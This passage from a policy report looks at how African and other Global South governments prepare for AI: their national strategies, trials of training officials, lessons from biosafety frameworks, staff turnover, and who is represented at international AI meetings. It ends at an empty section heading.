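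The comparison with Ghana weakens the case for drafting early. Ghana began its strategy in 2022 and approved one in February 2026. Kenya began in 2024, with little visible help from its taskforce, and published its strategy eleven months before Ghana's cabinet acted. Kenya's taskforce also shows how a country can prepare early for the wrong technology. In 2018 an official could reasonably have thought that blockchain mattered as much as AI, and a government that had rebuilt its land registry on that basis would have found it expensive to change course.

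### Mauritius and Rwanda

Mauritius was the first African state to have an AI strategy, according to the Government of Kenya, which reviewed its neighbours' policies before writing its own. The Mauritian strategy called AI the "cornerstone of the next national development model" and aimed to match AI tools to particular industries, train people and write rules that would encourage growth. The OECD reports that Mauritius now has a data strategy, an office to manage public data, a framework for sharing data between public bodies, and AI training for several groups. Ghana was still planning similar arrangements in 2025.

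Mauritius might have set up a data office even without its early AI strategy, because it is small, politically stable and several times richer per person than Kenya or Ghana. The strategy predates generative AI, and the government did not plan to update it until 2026, eight years after publishing it.

Rwanda is a useful contrast with Ghana because the same outsiders, GIZ and The Future Society, helped draft both countries' policies. The OECD dates Rwanda's policy to 2022 and says the country has since issued national guidelines on AI ethics. In an article from University College Dublin, Kwarkye calls Rwanda's attitude to foreign technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative". Rwanda ties control of data to national security because killers used identity records to choose victims in the genocide. It also concentrates on a few problems, such as rural health care, while Ghana's plans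 cover finance, transport, education and government.

The same advisers produced different policies, which suggests that the government's own aims matter more than a donor's template, whatever interests the foreign drafters had. Rwanda has also had one president since 2000, and its policy has never been through a change of ruling party. A funder cannot provide that continuity, and many Rwandans who oppose the government would not consider it an advantage.

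### What the strategies say about risk

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, looked at whether African governments' plans deal with the dangers of advanced AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements made by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union.

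They considered using software to sort the texts by topic but judged the texts too few and too varied for stable results. Instead they read each document in full and graded it by hand. They assessed each strategy's tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), how strongly it presented AI as a route to development, how much attention it gave to safety, and how specific it was about carrying out its plans. They sorted the governments' public statements into three groups by their balance between development and risk.

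Iluobe and Selvan distinguish two kinds of AI risk. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" risks grow as AI becomes more capable and include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, and systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

All fourteen frameworks got the highest grade for emphasis on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco got the highest grade, while Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia got the lowest. Where governments discussed safety, they wrote almost entirely about proximate risks. They gave little attention to structural risks in either their strategies or their speeches. Morocco went furthest in discussing advanced AI, and its speeches were the only ones to score below the top grade on development.

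The main finding is believable, and Ghana's unchanged pages on risk are consistent with it. The finer grades are less reliable. They rest on thirty-five statements from eleven sources, about three each, so one unusual speech could change a country's grade. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions on which AI was the main subject, left out some material because of language, and report no test of whether another reader would have given the same grades. Their measure of how specific a strategy is hardly separates the countries, since thirteen of the fourteen frameworks were "substantive" and only Mauritania's was "moderate". That grade can also mislead, because, as Ghana's two strategies show, a document can name a responsible agency and a year for every action and still go unused.

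Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that their grades describe what governments say in public, and that strategies tend to promise more than governments can do. They think neglecting structural risk is a mistake because early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. A government can use its own contracts to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which Iluobe and Selvan count as a structural risk. The case for leaving out the concentration of AI power is stronger, since a finance minister could argue that no African government can prevent it and that writing about it would not help.

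### Why plans stall

In March 2026 the OECD, the French development agency and the British foreign ministry brought officials from twelve African countries to Nairobi to discuss what was holding up their AI plans. The OECD's account of the workshop lists familiar shortages of electricity, computing power, good data and skilled staff. Trained people leave for better jobs abroad. Pilot projects get money, but the monitoring, maintenance and retraining that an AI system needs afterwards often go unfunded.

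Political obstacles explain more of what happened in Ghana and Kenya. Aid budgets are falling, many governments have little money to spare, and the benefits of AI may not arrive until after a minister has left office. Responsibility is spread across several ministries, and most countries have only recently set up ways to coordinate them, assign clear duties and check progress. As a result, a plan with forty actions for ten agencies can stall even if no one decides to stop it.

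The workshop advised starting with existing laws and regulators. Most African countries have some relevant rules on data protection, consumer protection or cybersecurity, and where regulators are weak, the OECD thinks better enforcement may achieve more than a new institution. Ghana's first strategy similarly suggested that the Data Protection Commission could house the Responsible AI Office until the office could stand alone. If the government had assigned two people at the commission to this work in 2023, it might have had some results by 2025.

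The workshop is limited evidence because officials responsible for a plan are more likely to blame a lack of money than their own choices, and two of the organisers fund this kind of work. The OECD does not rank the obstacles or say how many countries reported each one, so a funder cannot tell from this evidence whether another $1 million would do the most good if spent on salaries, computers or legal advice.

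Some governments also measure progress in ways that hide a stalled plan. Kenya's strategy sets regulatory targets such as the number of policies implemented, standards adopted, and laws reviewed and enacted. A ministry could meet most of these targets without inspecting any AI systems, which would be a form of isomorphic mimicry. Better targets would be the number of systems that a regulator had checked and the number that suppliers had to correct.

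### What a fair comparison would need

These cases cannot show what would have happened without the early work. Ghana would very probably have had an AI strategy by 2026 anyway. The OECD dates ten African strategies to 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had put AI on cabinet agendas, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024. The early draft may have saved Ghana's officials some months of writing, but it may also have done harm by encouraging them to reuse a 2022 plan that they should have rethought. In Kenya, the taskforce may have made officials more comfortable with the subject, an effect that would not appear in a list of names or recommendations.

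A researcher could compare Ghana with Togo and Uganda, which started later and, according to the OECD, were still developing their strategies in 2026. If Ghana has a funded and staffed AI regulator in 2029 and they do not, the early work will look more valuable. But foreign helpers tend to choose governments that are already interested, and those governments might have done better than the others even without help. Matching countries by income, population and internet use would not remove that difference in interest.

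A funder could test whether help with AI policy works by drawing lots to decide which governments receive it first. Suppose twenty governments ask for help, and the funder can help ten now and ten in four years (the figures are invented). Just before the second group's turn, researchers count the governments in each group that have made at least one supplier correct an AI system. If seven of the first group and three of the second have done so, the help appears to have worked. But if the help had made no difference and ten of the twenty would have succeeded anyway, the lottery alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. For eight against two, the figure is about 2%. With so few countries, a lottery could detect only a large effect. It would also need governments willing to wait, and those that waited might find another donor.

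A cheaper method is to trace particular decisions. A researcher could interview the officials who wrote Ghana's second strategy about when they first opened the 2023 text, what they would have used without it, and which recommendations they argued about. The researcher could also follow one recommendation, such as enforcing existing data-sharing rules, from the 2022 workshops to the commission's present caseload. If the commission's staff were checking AI systems because of that recommendation, there would be a record of who asked them to start and when.

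## Does training officials early have lasting effects?

Training is much easier to test than strategy-writing because a country has thousands of officials but only one national AI strategy. Researchers can randomly choose which officials attend a course, then later compare what they do with what the others do. They have done this in Brazil and Pakistan, though mostly with subjects other than AI governance. The best evidence on effects that last longer than two years comes from programmes that prepared governments for earlier technologies, especially genetically modified crops.

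### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

In 2016, a confederation of Brazilian municipalities held a convention in Brasília for mayors who were about to take office. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session there on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained how such letters work and presented trial results, including one from Peru where simple reminders raised compliance by 10%. The mayors took home a printed summary.

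About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached someone in 81% of them. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

This is a striking result for 45 minutes of teaching, but it is imprecise. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about zero and 21 points. The estimate also applies only to mayors who attended. Of every hundred mayors invited, 38 came and about four adopted the letters as a result. The session could still be good value because it cost little.

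The knowledge also spread inside the town halls. Tax officials whose mayors had attended gave more accurate estimates of what reminder letters achieve, although the officials had not attended themselves. If mayors share what they learn with their staff, a town could keep some of the knowledge after its mayor leaves. The trial could not test this because the mayors began four-year terms in January 2017 and the interviews ended in November 2018, before those terms were over.

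AI governance is harder to teach this way. Reminder letters are cheap and politically harmless, several trials have measured their effect, and a mayor can order them the following week. An instructor on AI governance has few measured effects to present, and the officials may not face a relevant decision for years. Hjort and colleagues warn that officials might act less readily on evidence about a costly or contentious policy. They also cannot rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

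A separate experiment tested how 764 Brazilian municipal officials react to foreign research. Officials estimated how much an early-childhood programme would help children in their own town, and then saw the result of a study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not move at all. They gave American studies as much weight as studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. This is mildly encouraging for foreign trainers, since so much research on AI comes from rich countries, but officials may also accept American findings that do not hold in Brazil.

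### Econometrics for Pakistani officials

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested a much more demanding course on about 200 new entrants to Pakistan's elite civil service. The paper calls them "deputy ministers", but they were career civil servants starting their training. They had passed an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year. A lottery gave each either a textbook on telling cause from correlation or a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words on their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed it. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

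Four to six months later, the officials with the textbook scored higher on the academy's exams, by 0.8 standard deviations in research methods and 0.5 in public policy. A gain of 0.8 would lift an average student above roughly 79% of the class. The academy set these exams for its own purposes, so the officials were not just giving the researchers the answers they wanted.

At six months, the officials also chose between deworming schoolchildren and building computer labs in a small town in Balochistan. They then read about a randomised trial in which deworming had raised people's hourly earnings by 13% twenty years later. Among trained officials who had expected a smaller benefit, the share choosing deworming about doubled. Officials given the self-help book hardly changed their beliefs.

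The course affected how officials used evidence for at least half a year. But the choice between deworming and computers was an exercise, so the officials did not have to find the money or explain the decision to a minister who had promised computers. The exams and exercises also did not measure what officials did once they had a post, which is what a funder of early AI training would most want to know.

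*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), a trial registration that shares the paper's title, describes a plan for a harder test with 300 tax officers. Some would study econometrics and others an unrelated subject. Half would also receive a summary of experimental evidence on tax reminders, and the rest a summary of weaker, correlational evidence. The researchers would measure the letters that officers sent and the tax that their districts collected. The registration reports no results. It was filed more than a year after the team had written up the first experiment, so it does not show that they had chosen that experiment's outcomes in advance.

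### Courses about AI

The trial closest to the question is also from Pakistan. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite officials to workshops on AI. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and led them to direct more money to digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned some officials to training in activism for AI fairness, which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and their funding for digitisation. Citizens' ratings on an online platform rose for officials who had taken the AI training, particularly for their handling of land disputes, and fell for those who had taken the fairness training.

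This is good evidence that a course on AI can change what officials do as well as what they think, but the decisions that changed were about how much AI to use. A larger digital budget might pay for a well-tested land registry or for a fraud detector that nobody has checked, and the outcomes don't show which. The direction of the change also depended on the syllabus, so a funder who chooses the syllabus may also be choosing the policy. These findings make Araujo's fear that talk of catching up would crowd out safety look more serious.

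Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021), in *Training Policymakers in AI*, registered what was probably the same trial. They planned to divide 300 officials equally among a workshop on the benefits of AI, a workshop on its harms and no training, over two days in November 2021. If this is the same trial, officials were learning about AI a year before ChatGPT came out, so it would be a rare test of early training.

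In a newer trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts and divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. Again, the trial was about using AI, not governing it, but it suggests that general lessons about technology do less than training for a particular task.

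The other trials fit this pattern. The Brazilian mayors learnt about one kind of letter that they could send straight away. In *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), training junior Pakistani officials in the usefulness of empathy doubled their blood donations, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. Training seems to work best when people soon have something specific to do with it. That is awkward for early engagement, which is meant to prepare officials for decisions that nobody can yet describe. Most of this evidence also comes from one group of researchers in one country.

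Most courses for officials are never tested in a trial. Organisations such as AI Safety Asia and the Simon Institute in Geneva train civil servants or diplomats, and governments run much larger programmes. Pakistan's IT ministry has begun training 10,000 officials in AI, according to APP's *10,000 govt officials receiving training in AI skills*. Such figures only show how many people attended.

In 1959 the American education researcher Donald Kirkpatrick distinguished four things an evaluator of training can measure: whether people liked it, what they learnt, whether they behave differently at work, and what improved as a result. A trainer can ask participants on the last afternoon whether they liked an AI course. To measure what they learnt, the trainer could give them a contract with five hidden faults before the course and again six months after it. To find out whether they behave differently,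 someone has to read the contracts they later sign. High ratings don't show that decisions have changed, because a participant may give a course five out of five for its good speaker and pleasant hotel, then sign the next contract without reading it.

### Biosafety rules in 123 countries

Genetically modified crops provide the best record of what happens when foreign funders prepare many governments for a technology that most do not yet use. In 2000, governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving living modified organisms, such as seeds, safely between countries. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then helped 123 countries draft national biosafety frameworks, mostly with money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries. Each framework was supposed to include a policy, legal rules, a system for handling applications,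 monitoring and enforcement, and ways for the public to take part.

The project began in June 2001 and was due to take three and a half years, but the last countries finished in 2011. It cost about $47 million. Risoli and Niggebrügge assessed the project for UNEP's Evaluation Office in *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (2016), looking closely at a sample of 37 countries.

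| What the country had | Countries, out of 37 |
|---|---:|
| A draft framework | 37 |
| A draft that the evaluators rated moderately satisfactory or better | 23 |
| Legal and administrative rules fully in place | 11 |
| An established way of budgeting for the work | 11 |
| Adequate institutional capacity to administer the rules | 6 |

The last three rows are the governments' own answers, so they may be too favourable. Many other countries reported partial progress. For example, 15 said their rules were partly in place, and 21 said they had adequate capacity "to some extent". Across all 123 countries, Risoli and Niggebrügge estimate that 25–30% had moved steadily towards a working system by early 2016, 40–50% had made some progress, and the rest had taken no significant steps after writing their drafts.

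The cost per country depends on what counts as success. The project spent about $380,000 per draft. If the sample is representative, around 20 of the 123 countries had adequate capacity, which works out at more than $2 million for each of them. Even this is too low, because it leaves out some 50 follow-up projects that UNEP ran to help countries put their drafts into practice. In all, the GEF gave UNEP about $106 million for biosafety between 2001 and 2015.

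The GEF's evaluation office rated the project's outcomes moderately satisfactory, whereas UNEP's had rated them satisfactory, but it agreed that the benefits were moderately unlikely to last (Watts 2017, *Terminal Evaluation Review form*). Administration took up 33% of the GEF's money. In-country spending ranged from about $100,000 to $200,000 per country, and higher spending was not associated with a better draft.

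Several problems arose between the drafts and the working systems. The regional training workshops lasted about four days and had 60 to 100 participants, so they could do little more than introduce the subject. Laos began work on its biosafety law in 2004 and passed it in 2014, and Egypt and Kenya also needed close to a decade. Officials trained at the start may have retired or moved on by the end. In Mauritius, the government approved only part of the regulations, and an evaluation of the follow-up project there blamed the delay for "the loss of acquired skills and capacities".

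In most countries, the technology also did not arrive. Only 28 of the 147 treaty members eligible for GEF money had recorded any decision on a modified organism, and ten countries had made 93% of those decisions. In the other countries, officials trained to assess the risks had no cases to work on. A civil servant who studies dangerous AI capabilities in 2026 could likewise have no use for the training if they spend the next five years approving office software.

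Some of the preparation proved useful where applications did arrive. Thirteen of the 37 countries had received a request to release a modified organism into the environment, and 11 of them had made a decision. Six approved a release, and five refused or asked for more information. Only four of the six had published a risk assessment. Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, the Philippines and Zimbabwe put their frameworks into practice without a UNEP follow-up project or before one was offered, although some had help from other donors. Ghana passed its biosafety law in 2011.

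Nobody knows how many of these countries would have written rules without help, because the evaluation had no comparison group and countries that joined the protocol had to put rules in place anyway. This obligation makes biosafety an easier case than AI, since no comparable treaty requires governments to build an AI regulator. A company that wants to plant modified maize also has to apply for permission, which gives officials a reason to use what they know, whereas a hospital can start using an AI system without asking anybody. With the same kind of help, countries would probably make less progress on AI governance than they did on biosafety, unless governments create a similar point at which officials have to make a decision, for instance by requiring approval before a public body buys an AI system.

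### Cybercrime and geoengineering

Two other programmes were timed differently from the biosafety programmes. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, has helped governments around the world write cybercrime laws in line with its Budapest Convention of 2001. From 2013 to 2016 it ran a project with the European Union that gave priority to seven countries: Mauritius, Morocco, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Tonga. By the end of 2018, all but South Africa had joined the convention.

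Six out of seven is a much better rate than biosafety achieved, but the countries were not typical. They had already signed the convention or shown that they wanted to join. Their police were also dealing with online fraud at the time, so the training met an existing need. The cybercrime case is therefore better evidence for helping governments once a problem has appeared than for preparing them beforehand. Joining a convention is also only a formal step. A better measure would be how many cases the police solve, or how quickly a country answers a foreign request for electronic evidence. A law can also be used in ways its supporters did not intend, as when Nigerian police arrested journalists under the country's 2015 cybercrime act.

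Solar geoengineering is closer to advanced AI, because the preparation has come before any large-scale use. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. A few rich countries might be able to do this, and everyone would live with the effects on rainfall and harvests. Since 2018, the Degrees Initiative, a British charity that began in 2010 under another name, has paid scientists in developing countries to study how geoengineering would affect their regions. It takes no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

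In 2023, African environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to examine the technology, and African delegates argued for the non-use agreement. Governments could not agree, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal. African governments therefore had their own position before anyone had deployed the technology.

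It is much harder to say who prepared them. Campaigners against geoengineering had been pressing for exactly this position, and the charity's scientists were producing research, not advice on how to vote. Crediting the charity would require evidence that officials used the research or consulted the scientists. But its method does have one advantage over a workshop, because a researcher with a grant has a reason to keep working on the subject and may still be at the same university to answer questions after two or three changes of environment minister.

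### How quickly trained officials disappear

If a government trains 40 officials and loses a fifth of those remaining each year (an assumed rate), it will have about 20 left after three years and about 10 after six.

The problem is worse if the officials work in different places. Suppose the 40 come from ten ministries, four from each. Each person has about a 26% chance of still being there after six years. If they leave independently, the chance that all four have left a given ministry is 0.74⁴, or about 30%. On average, about three of the ten ministries would then have nobody who had taken the course, and one of them might be the ministry about to buy the software.

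Elected officials can leave office sooner. Only 16% of the mayors in the trial by Hjort and colleagues were starting a second term, so about five in six of the towns had just changed mayors. Of 40 mayors trained in such towns a year before the election, only about six would have remained in office after it. This probably overstates the usual loss, because a political crisis had made it unusually hard for Brazilian incumbents to win in 2016, and new mayors may have been keener to attend the convention. Still, mayors trained just after an election should have nearly four years to use what they learned, while most of those trained just before one may leave office before they can use it.

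Career civil servants usually stay longer than politicians, but AI training could make them leave. Okolo and Raji note that large technology companies in richer countries offer salaries that organisations in Global Majority countries struggle to match. If 30% of the trained officials left each year instead of 20%, about 14 would remain after three years and 5 after six. Some of those who leave will only have moved to another department, so their original office loses their knowledge but the government keeps it.

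The table compares a single course with two ways of slowing the loss. It assumes that 20% of officials leave each year, and that a successor with a good written checklist does half as well as a trained official.

| Arrangement | At the start | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One course | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| One course and a checklist for successors | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| A course each year for the eight newcomers | 40 | 40 | 40 |

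A checklist costs almost nothing to copy, but it goes out of date. If changes in AI halved its usefulness every three years, the figure of 25 would fall to about 14. That rate is plausible, since the OECD had to revise its definition of AI after only four years. A checklist for buying software may last longer than one for spotting dangerous capabilities, because questions about who owns the data and who can cancel the contract change slowly.

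Repeat training keeps the number of trained officials steady for as long as somebody pays for it. The surest way to sustain it is to include it in a curriculum required of every new official. Pakistan's Civil Services Academy has added an introductory AI module covering ethics and administrative uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Government introduces artificial intelligence training for CSS officers*. At the opening, the minister addressed a special intake of 108 probationary officers from Balochistan and Sindh. If the academy keeps the module and updates it, each new intake will partly replace the trained officials who leave. The UNDP project at the training centre in Ghana could have a similar effect if the centre keeps teaching the subject after the Japanese funding ends. If it does not, the number of trained officials will fall as in the first row of the table.

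A standing unit, by contrast, can keep its skills when staff leave, because colleagues train the newcomers. A unit of four that loses a fifth of its staff each year has to replace somebody about every fifteen months. If newcomers take six months to learn the job, on average only a tenth of the staff would still be learning at any time. The unit would be about as capable in its tenth year as in its second. But it needs money for salaries every year, and only 11 of the 37 countries in the biosafety sample reported an established way of budgeting for the work.

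### A trial of early AI training

The Brazilian trial could serve as a model for a trial of AI training for officials. A large country has thousands of local governments that buy similar software, and Brazil has 5,570 municipalities. The AI trial should assign whole offices to training rather than individuals, because colleagues share what they learn, as the Brazilian tax officials did.

A trial to test whether early training has lasting effects would need four groups of offices. Officials in the first would take a course now. Those in the second would take the same course now and also get a checklist and yearly training for newcomers. Those in the third would get no training until their office was about to buy its first important AI system, when an adviser would teach them the same material in a week. The fourth group would receive nothing until the trial ended. Without the third group,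 the trial could show that training works but not that it has to come early.

Auditors who did not know which group each office was in would check the offices after one, three and six years, so that at least one election fell in between. They would record whether the office used any AI system that affected residents but lacked a right of appeal, access for independent testers or a duty on the supplier to report failures. They would have to count every office, including those that had bought no AI. If the course persuaded the most careless offices not to buy any, comparing only contracts would miss one of its main benefits.

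The number of offices the trial needs depends on how many officials attend the course. Suppose the course raised the share of well-protected offices from 32% to 42%, the same change as among the Brazilian mayors who attended. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, the trial would need about 340 offices in each of its four groups, or 1,360 in all. If attendance were voluntary and only 38% came, the average gain would shrink to about four percentage points, and each group would need around 2,300 offices, which for four groups is more than Brazil has. The course should therefore be a normal part of the job, as it was at the Pakistani academy. But officials may resist a lottery. The academy does not allow researchers to assign its on-site training at random, and the econometrics trial was possible only because the pandemic had moved the teaching online.

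If offices with early training did better after three years than those that received help at the time of purchase, that would be strong evidence for starting early. If the two did equally well, a funder should pay for advisers whom any office can call when needed, which would be cheaper because many offices would never call. A gain that was clear after one year but gone after six would suggest that staff turnover had erased it, especially if the gain lasted in offices with checklists and yearly training.

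Such a trial would provide little evidence about preparing diplomats for a treaty or a cabinet for an emergency, because those decisions are rare and few people make them. For these cases, the best available test is probably a realistic exercise in which trained and untrained officials handle the same invented crisis, and judges who do not know who was trained compare their decisions. The exercise would have the same weakness as the choice between deworming and computers in Balochistan, because nobody would have to live with the result.

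## Who gains from engagement and who is left out

Even a course with lasting effects helps only the people invited to it. More countries have gained places at international meetings on AI since 2023, but some forums have opened up far more than others. The person who fills a country's place often comes from a small group in its capital. The organisations that pay for courses and flights also have their own reasons for doing so.

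### Which countries have a seat

The UN dialogue is the most open forum. Of the UN's 193 member states, 163 sent delegations to Geneva in July 2026, and CADE counts more than 1,000 other organisations there. The network of government institutes that test advanced AI is much narrower. AISI lists ten members. Kenya is the only one of Africa's 54 countries among them, and none is from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands. The network writes guidance on how to test models, while the dialogue has so far produced a summary of what people said, so most countries are included only in the least technical discussions.

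The network grew out of agreements among a few governments. According to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), ten countries signed a statement on safety testing at the first AI summit in 2023, and ten signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science at the second in 2024. But Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)* argues that some absences are deliberate, because Southeast Asian governments hold back from some meetings to avoid appearing to side with the United States or China.

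The UN was more deliberate about balance in choosing its scientific panel. It received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for the forty seats, and it considered geography and gender as well as expertise. The UN's *Panel Members* lists eight people from African states: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. They hold a fifth of the seats, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population.

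African institutions gained less from the panel than its members' nationalities suggest. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and another runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. A professor at Princeton may understand Senegal's needs very well, but her students and research money are mostly in New Jersey. Four panel members, including the head of the Microsoft laboratory, work for large American technology companies, and no member is from a Pacific island state.

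Older agreements include few poorer countries. Egypt is the only African country that Okolo and Raji list as following the OECD's AI principles. They found that no Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty by July 2025, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it.

African participation stayed low even when a summit was held in the Global South. Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, reports that only two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Eleven African countries endorsed its declaration. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* puts the total at 91 countries and organisations, so African countries made up about 12% of signatories, compared with 28% of UN members.

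Nalwoga suspects that the organisers consulted Africans too little or chose an agenda that did not suit them. Lack of interest in AI declarations is an unlikely explanation, because 49 of the African Union's 55 members had endorsed one in Kigali ten months earlier. Africans wrote that declaration, and it came with a proposed $60 billion fund. Either fact could explain the difference.

### India, Kenya and Fiji

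A programme for "the Global South" has to suit countries with very little in common. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort these countries by what their governments are able to do and what they want most. They judge ability by a country's infrastructure, research, capital, skilled people and institutions. A government's top priority may be development, compliance with safety rules, independence from foreign technology, or a voice through regional bodies.

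The answers sort countries into four types. "Sovereignty-shaping" countries have enough money or market power to promote their own rules. "Rule-balancing" countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, keep their options open through non-binding regional guidelines. "Development-first" countries treat AI policy as part of the fight against poverty, and "external-embedding" countries rely on rules and tools that outsiders supply.

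| | India | Kenya | Fiji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Sovereignty-shaping | Development-first | External-embedding |
| Rank for government AI readiness, out of 195 | 27 | 68 | 108 |
| Share of people online | 65% | 35% | 75% |
| Data centres | 296 | 19 | No figure |
| First national AI strategy | 2018 | 2025 | None yet |

These three countries need different kinds of help and can't be ranked on a single scale of progress. Fiji has a larger share of its people online than India but no AI strategy, only a plan to write a national framework by 2027. India could use help negotiating access to chips. Kenya has a strategy but needs people and money to carry it out. Fiji might gain most from a contract template that lets it leave a supplier, since Cai and Guan advise such states to look for systems that are "usable, maintainable, and exitable".

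The boundaries between the types are less clear than the table suggests. Uruguay ranks 55th for readiness but belongs to the type with the weakest capacity, while Mexico ranks 77th and belongs to the strongest. Cai and Guan call Uruguay a borderline case. Some of their data are also doubtful. Their table lists a 2023 strategy for Senegal, but they write in the text that the country is still drafting one. They put Kenya's internet use at 35%, whereas Macdonald (2025), in *Policy Advice Systems and Digital Tools in Policymaking*, a Stellenbosch University study, cites 48% for early 2025. The typology is a good reason to ask what a particular government needs, but funders should not use it to allocate money.

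### Whether a few hubs get most of the help

Kenya appears often in news about African AI policy. In September 2026, for example, its government signed a five-year agreement with a group at Stanford's Hoover Institution to apply data and AI to policy (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*, 2026). A long list of Kenyan projects would prove that help is concentrated in Kenya only if someone had searched just as hard for projects in countries such as Chad.

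Several AI programmes that could have gone to many countries went to places that use English for official business and already had strong universities or technology companies. A project to build what NTU Singapore (2025) calls the largest African language dataset for AI has sites in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Britain is paying for a public computing cluster at the University of Cape Town, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. Microsoft and IBM put research centres in Nairobi, and Google put its first African one in Accra.

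The examples in this section suggest that engagement leans towards English-speaking hubs, but there are exceptions. The mobile industry's association has a language project with the governments of Nigeria, Kenya, Togo, Namibia and Benin, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa launches AI initiative for languages*, and Togo and Benin are French-speaking. Canada's IDRC supports a laboratory in Burkina Faso. The examples do not show how strong the lean is. Measuring it would require adding up spending by country and separating out courses held in one capital for officials from a whole region.

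The list of African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025 roughly shows which had got furthest. None of the thirteen was Portuguese-speaking, so Angola, Mozambique and three much smaller states were absent. French-speaking countries did better, with Algeria, Benin, Senegal and Tunisia on the list, though Cai and Guan think French-speaking Africa is much less visible in international discussion of AI than English-speaking Africa.

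Poorer countries were less likely to have an AI strategy, but the gap was smaller than might be expected. The UN classes 32 African countries as least developed, a category for countries with low incomes, weak health and education, and fragile economies. Six of them had a strategy or draft (19%), compared with seven of the other 22 (32%). Having a strategy is a poor measure of a country's ability to govern AI, but outsiders often help to write one, so the list gives some idea of where their help went.

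Small island states differ even more among themselves. In the Caribbean, Barbados has hosted an AI safety summit, and a diplomat from Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the next UN dialogue. Mauritius was the first African country with an AI strategy. In the Pacific islands, by contrast, Okolo and Raji found no country with a framework devoted to AI governance, although Papua New Guinea was finishing one on adopting AI. Governments there have concentrated on more general digital policy, which is reasonable where the internet connection is unreliable.

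### Who receives the invitation

An organiser in Geneva or London who wants Kenya represented at a meeting has to decide whom to invite. The natural choice is someone from the ministry with "digital" or "communications" in its name. Such ministries led the work on AI policy in Kenya, Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Cambodia. They usually know the subject best and can answer an email in English within a few days, so inviting them makes sense for a first meeting.

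But other parts of government make many of the decisions that affect people. A social ministry buys the software that scores children. A labour ministry is responsible for the people who label AI training data, and a finance ministry decides whether an AI regulator has any staff. In Kenya, 47 county governments run most public health services, so a county hospital could sign a contract for a diagnostic program without anyone there having met an official who took the course in Nairobi.

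Parliaments have a similar problem. The IPU, an association of the world's parliaments, advised parliamentarians who wanted to attend the UN dialogue to join their national delegations. That gives a government some control over which of its critics in parliament can attend, even though they will vote on any AI bill.

Outside government, organisers know researchers and campaigners in the capital best. Many of them represent wider groups, but they cannot know everything that a nurse or farmer knows. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at the launch of a Southern research network in New Delhi. In some local languages, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken would use a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water", and an AI health adviser could miss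 that she needs care quickly. Better translation would fix that problem, but not the one raised by Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub, who warned that a farming tool with a male voice might provoke violence against women who use it in places where men are suspicious of such contact.

Data workers are also easy to miss because their complaints are about wages, distressing material and sudden dismissal, which a government seeking investment from foreign technology companies may not want to hear. Macdonald's list of groups involved in Kenyan policymaking includes companies, churches and think tanks but no trade unions. Kenyan labellers may still have taken part in consultations as members of the public.

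### How Kenya consulted on its strategy

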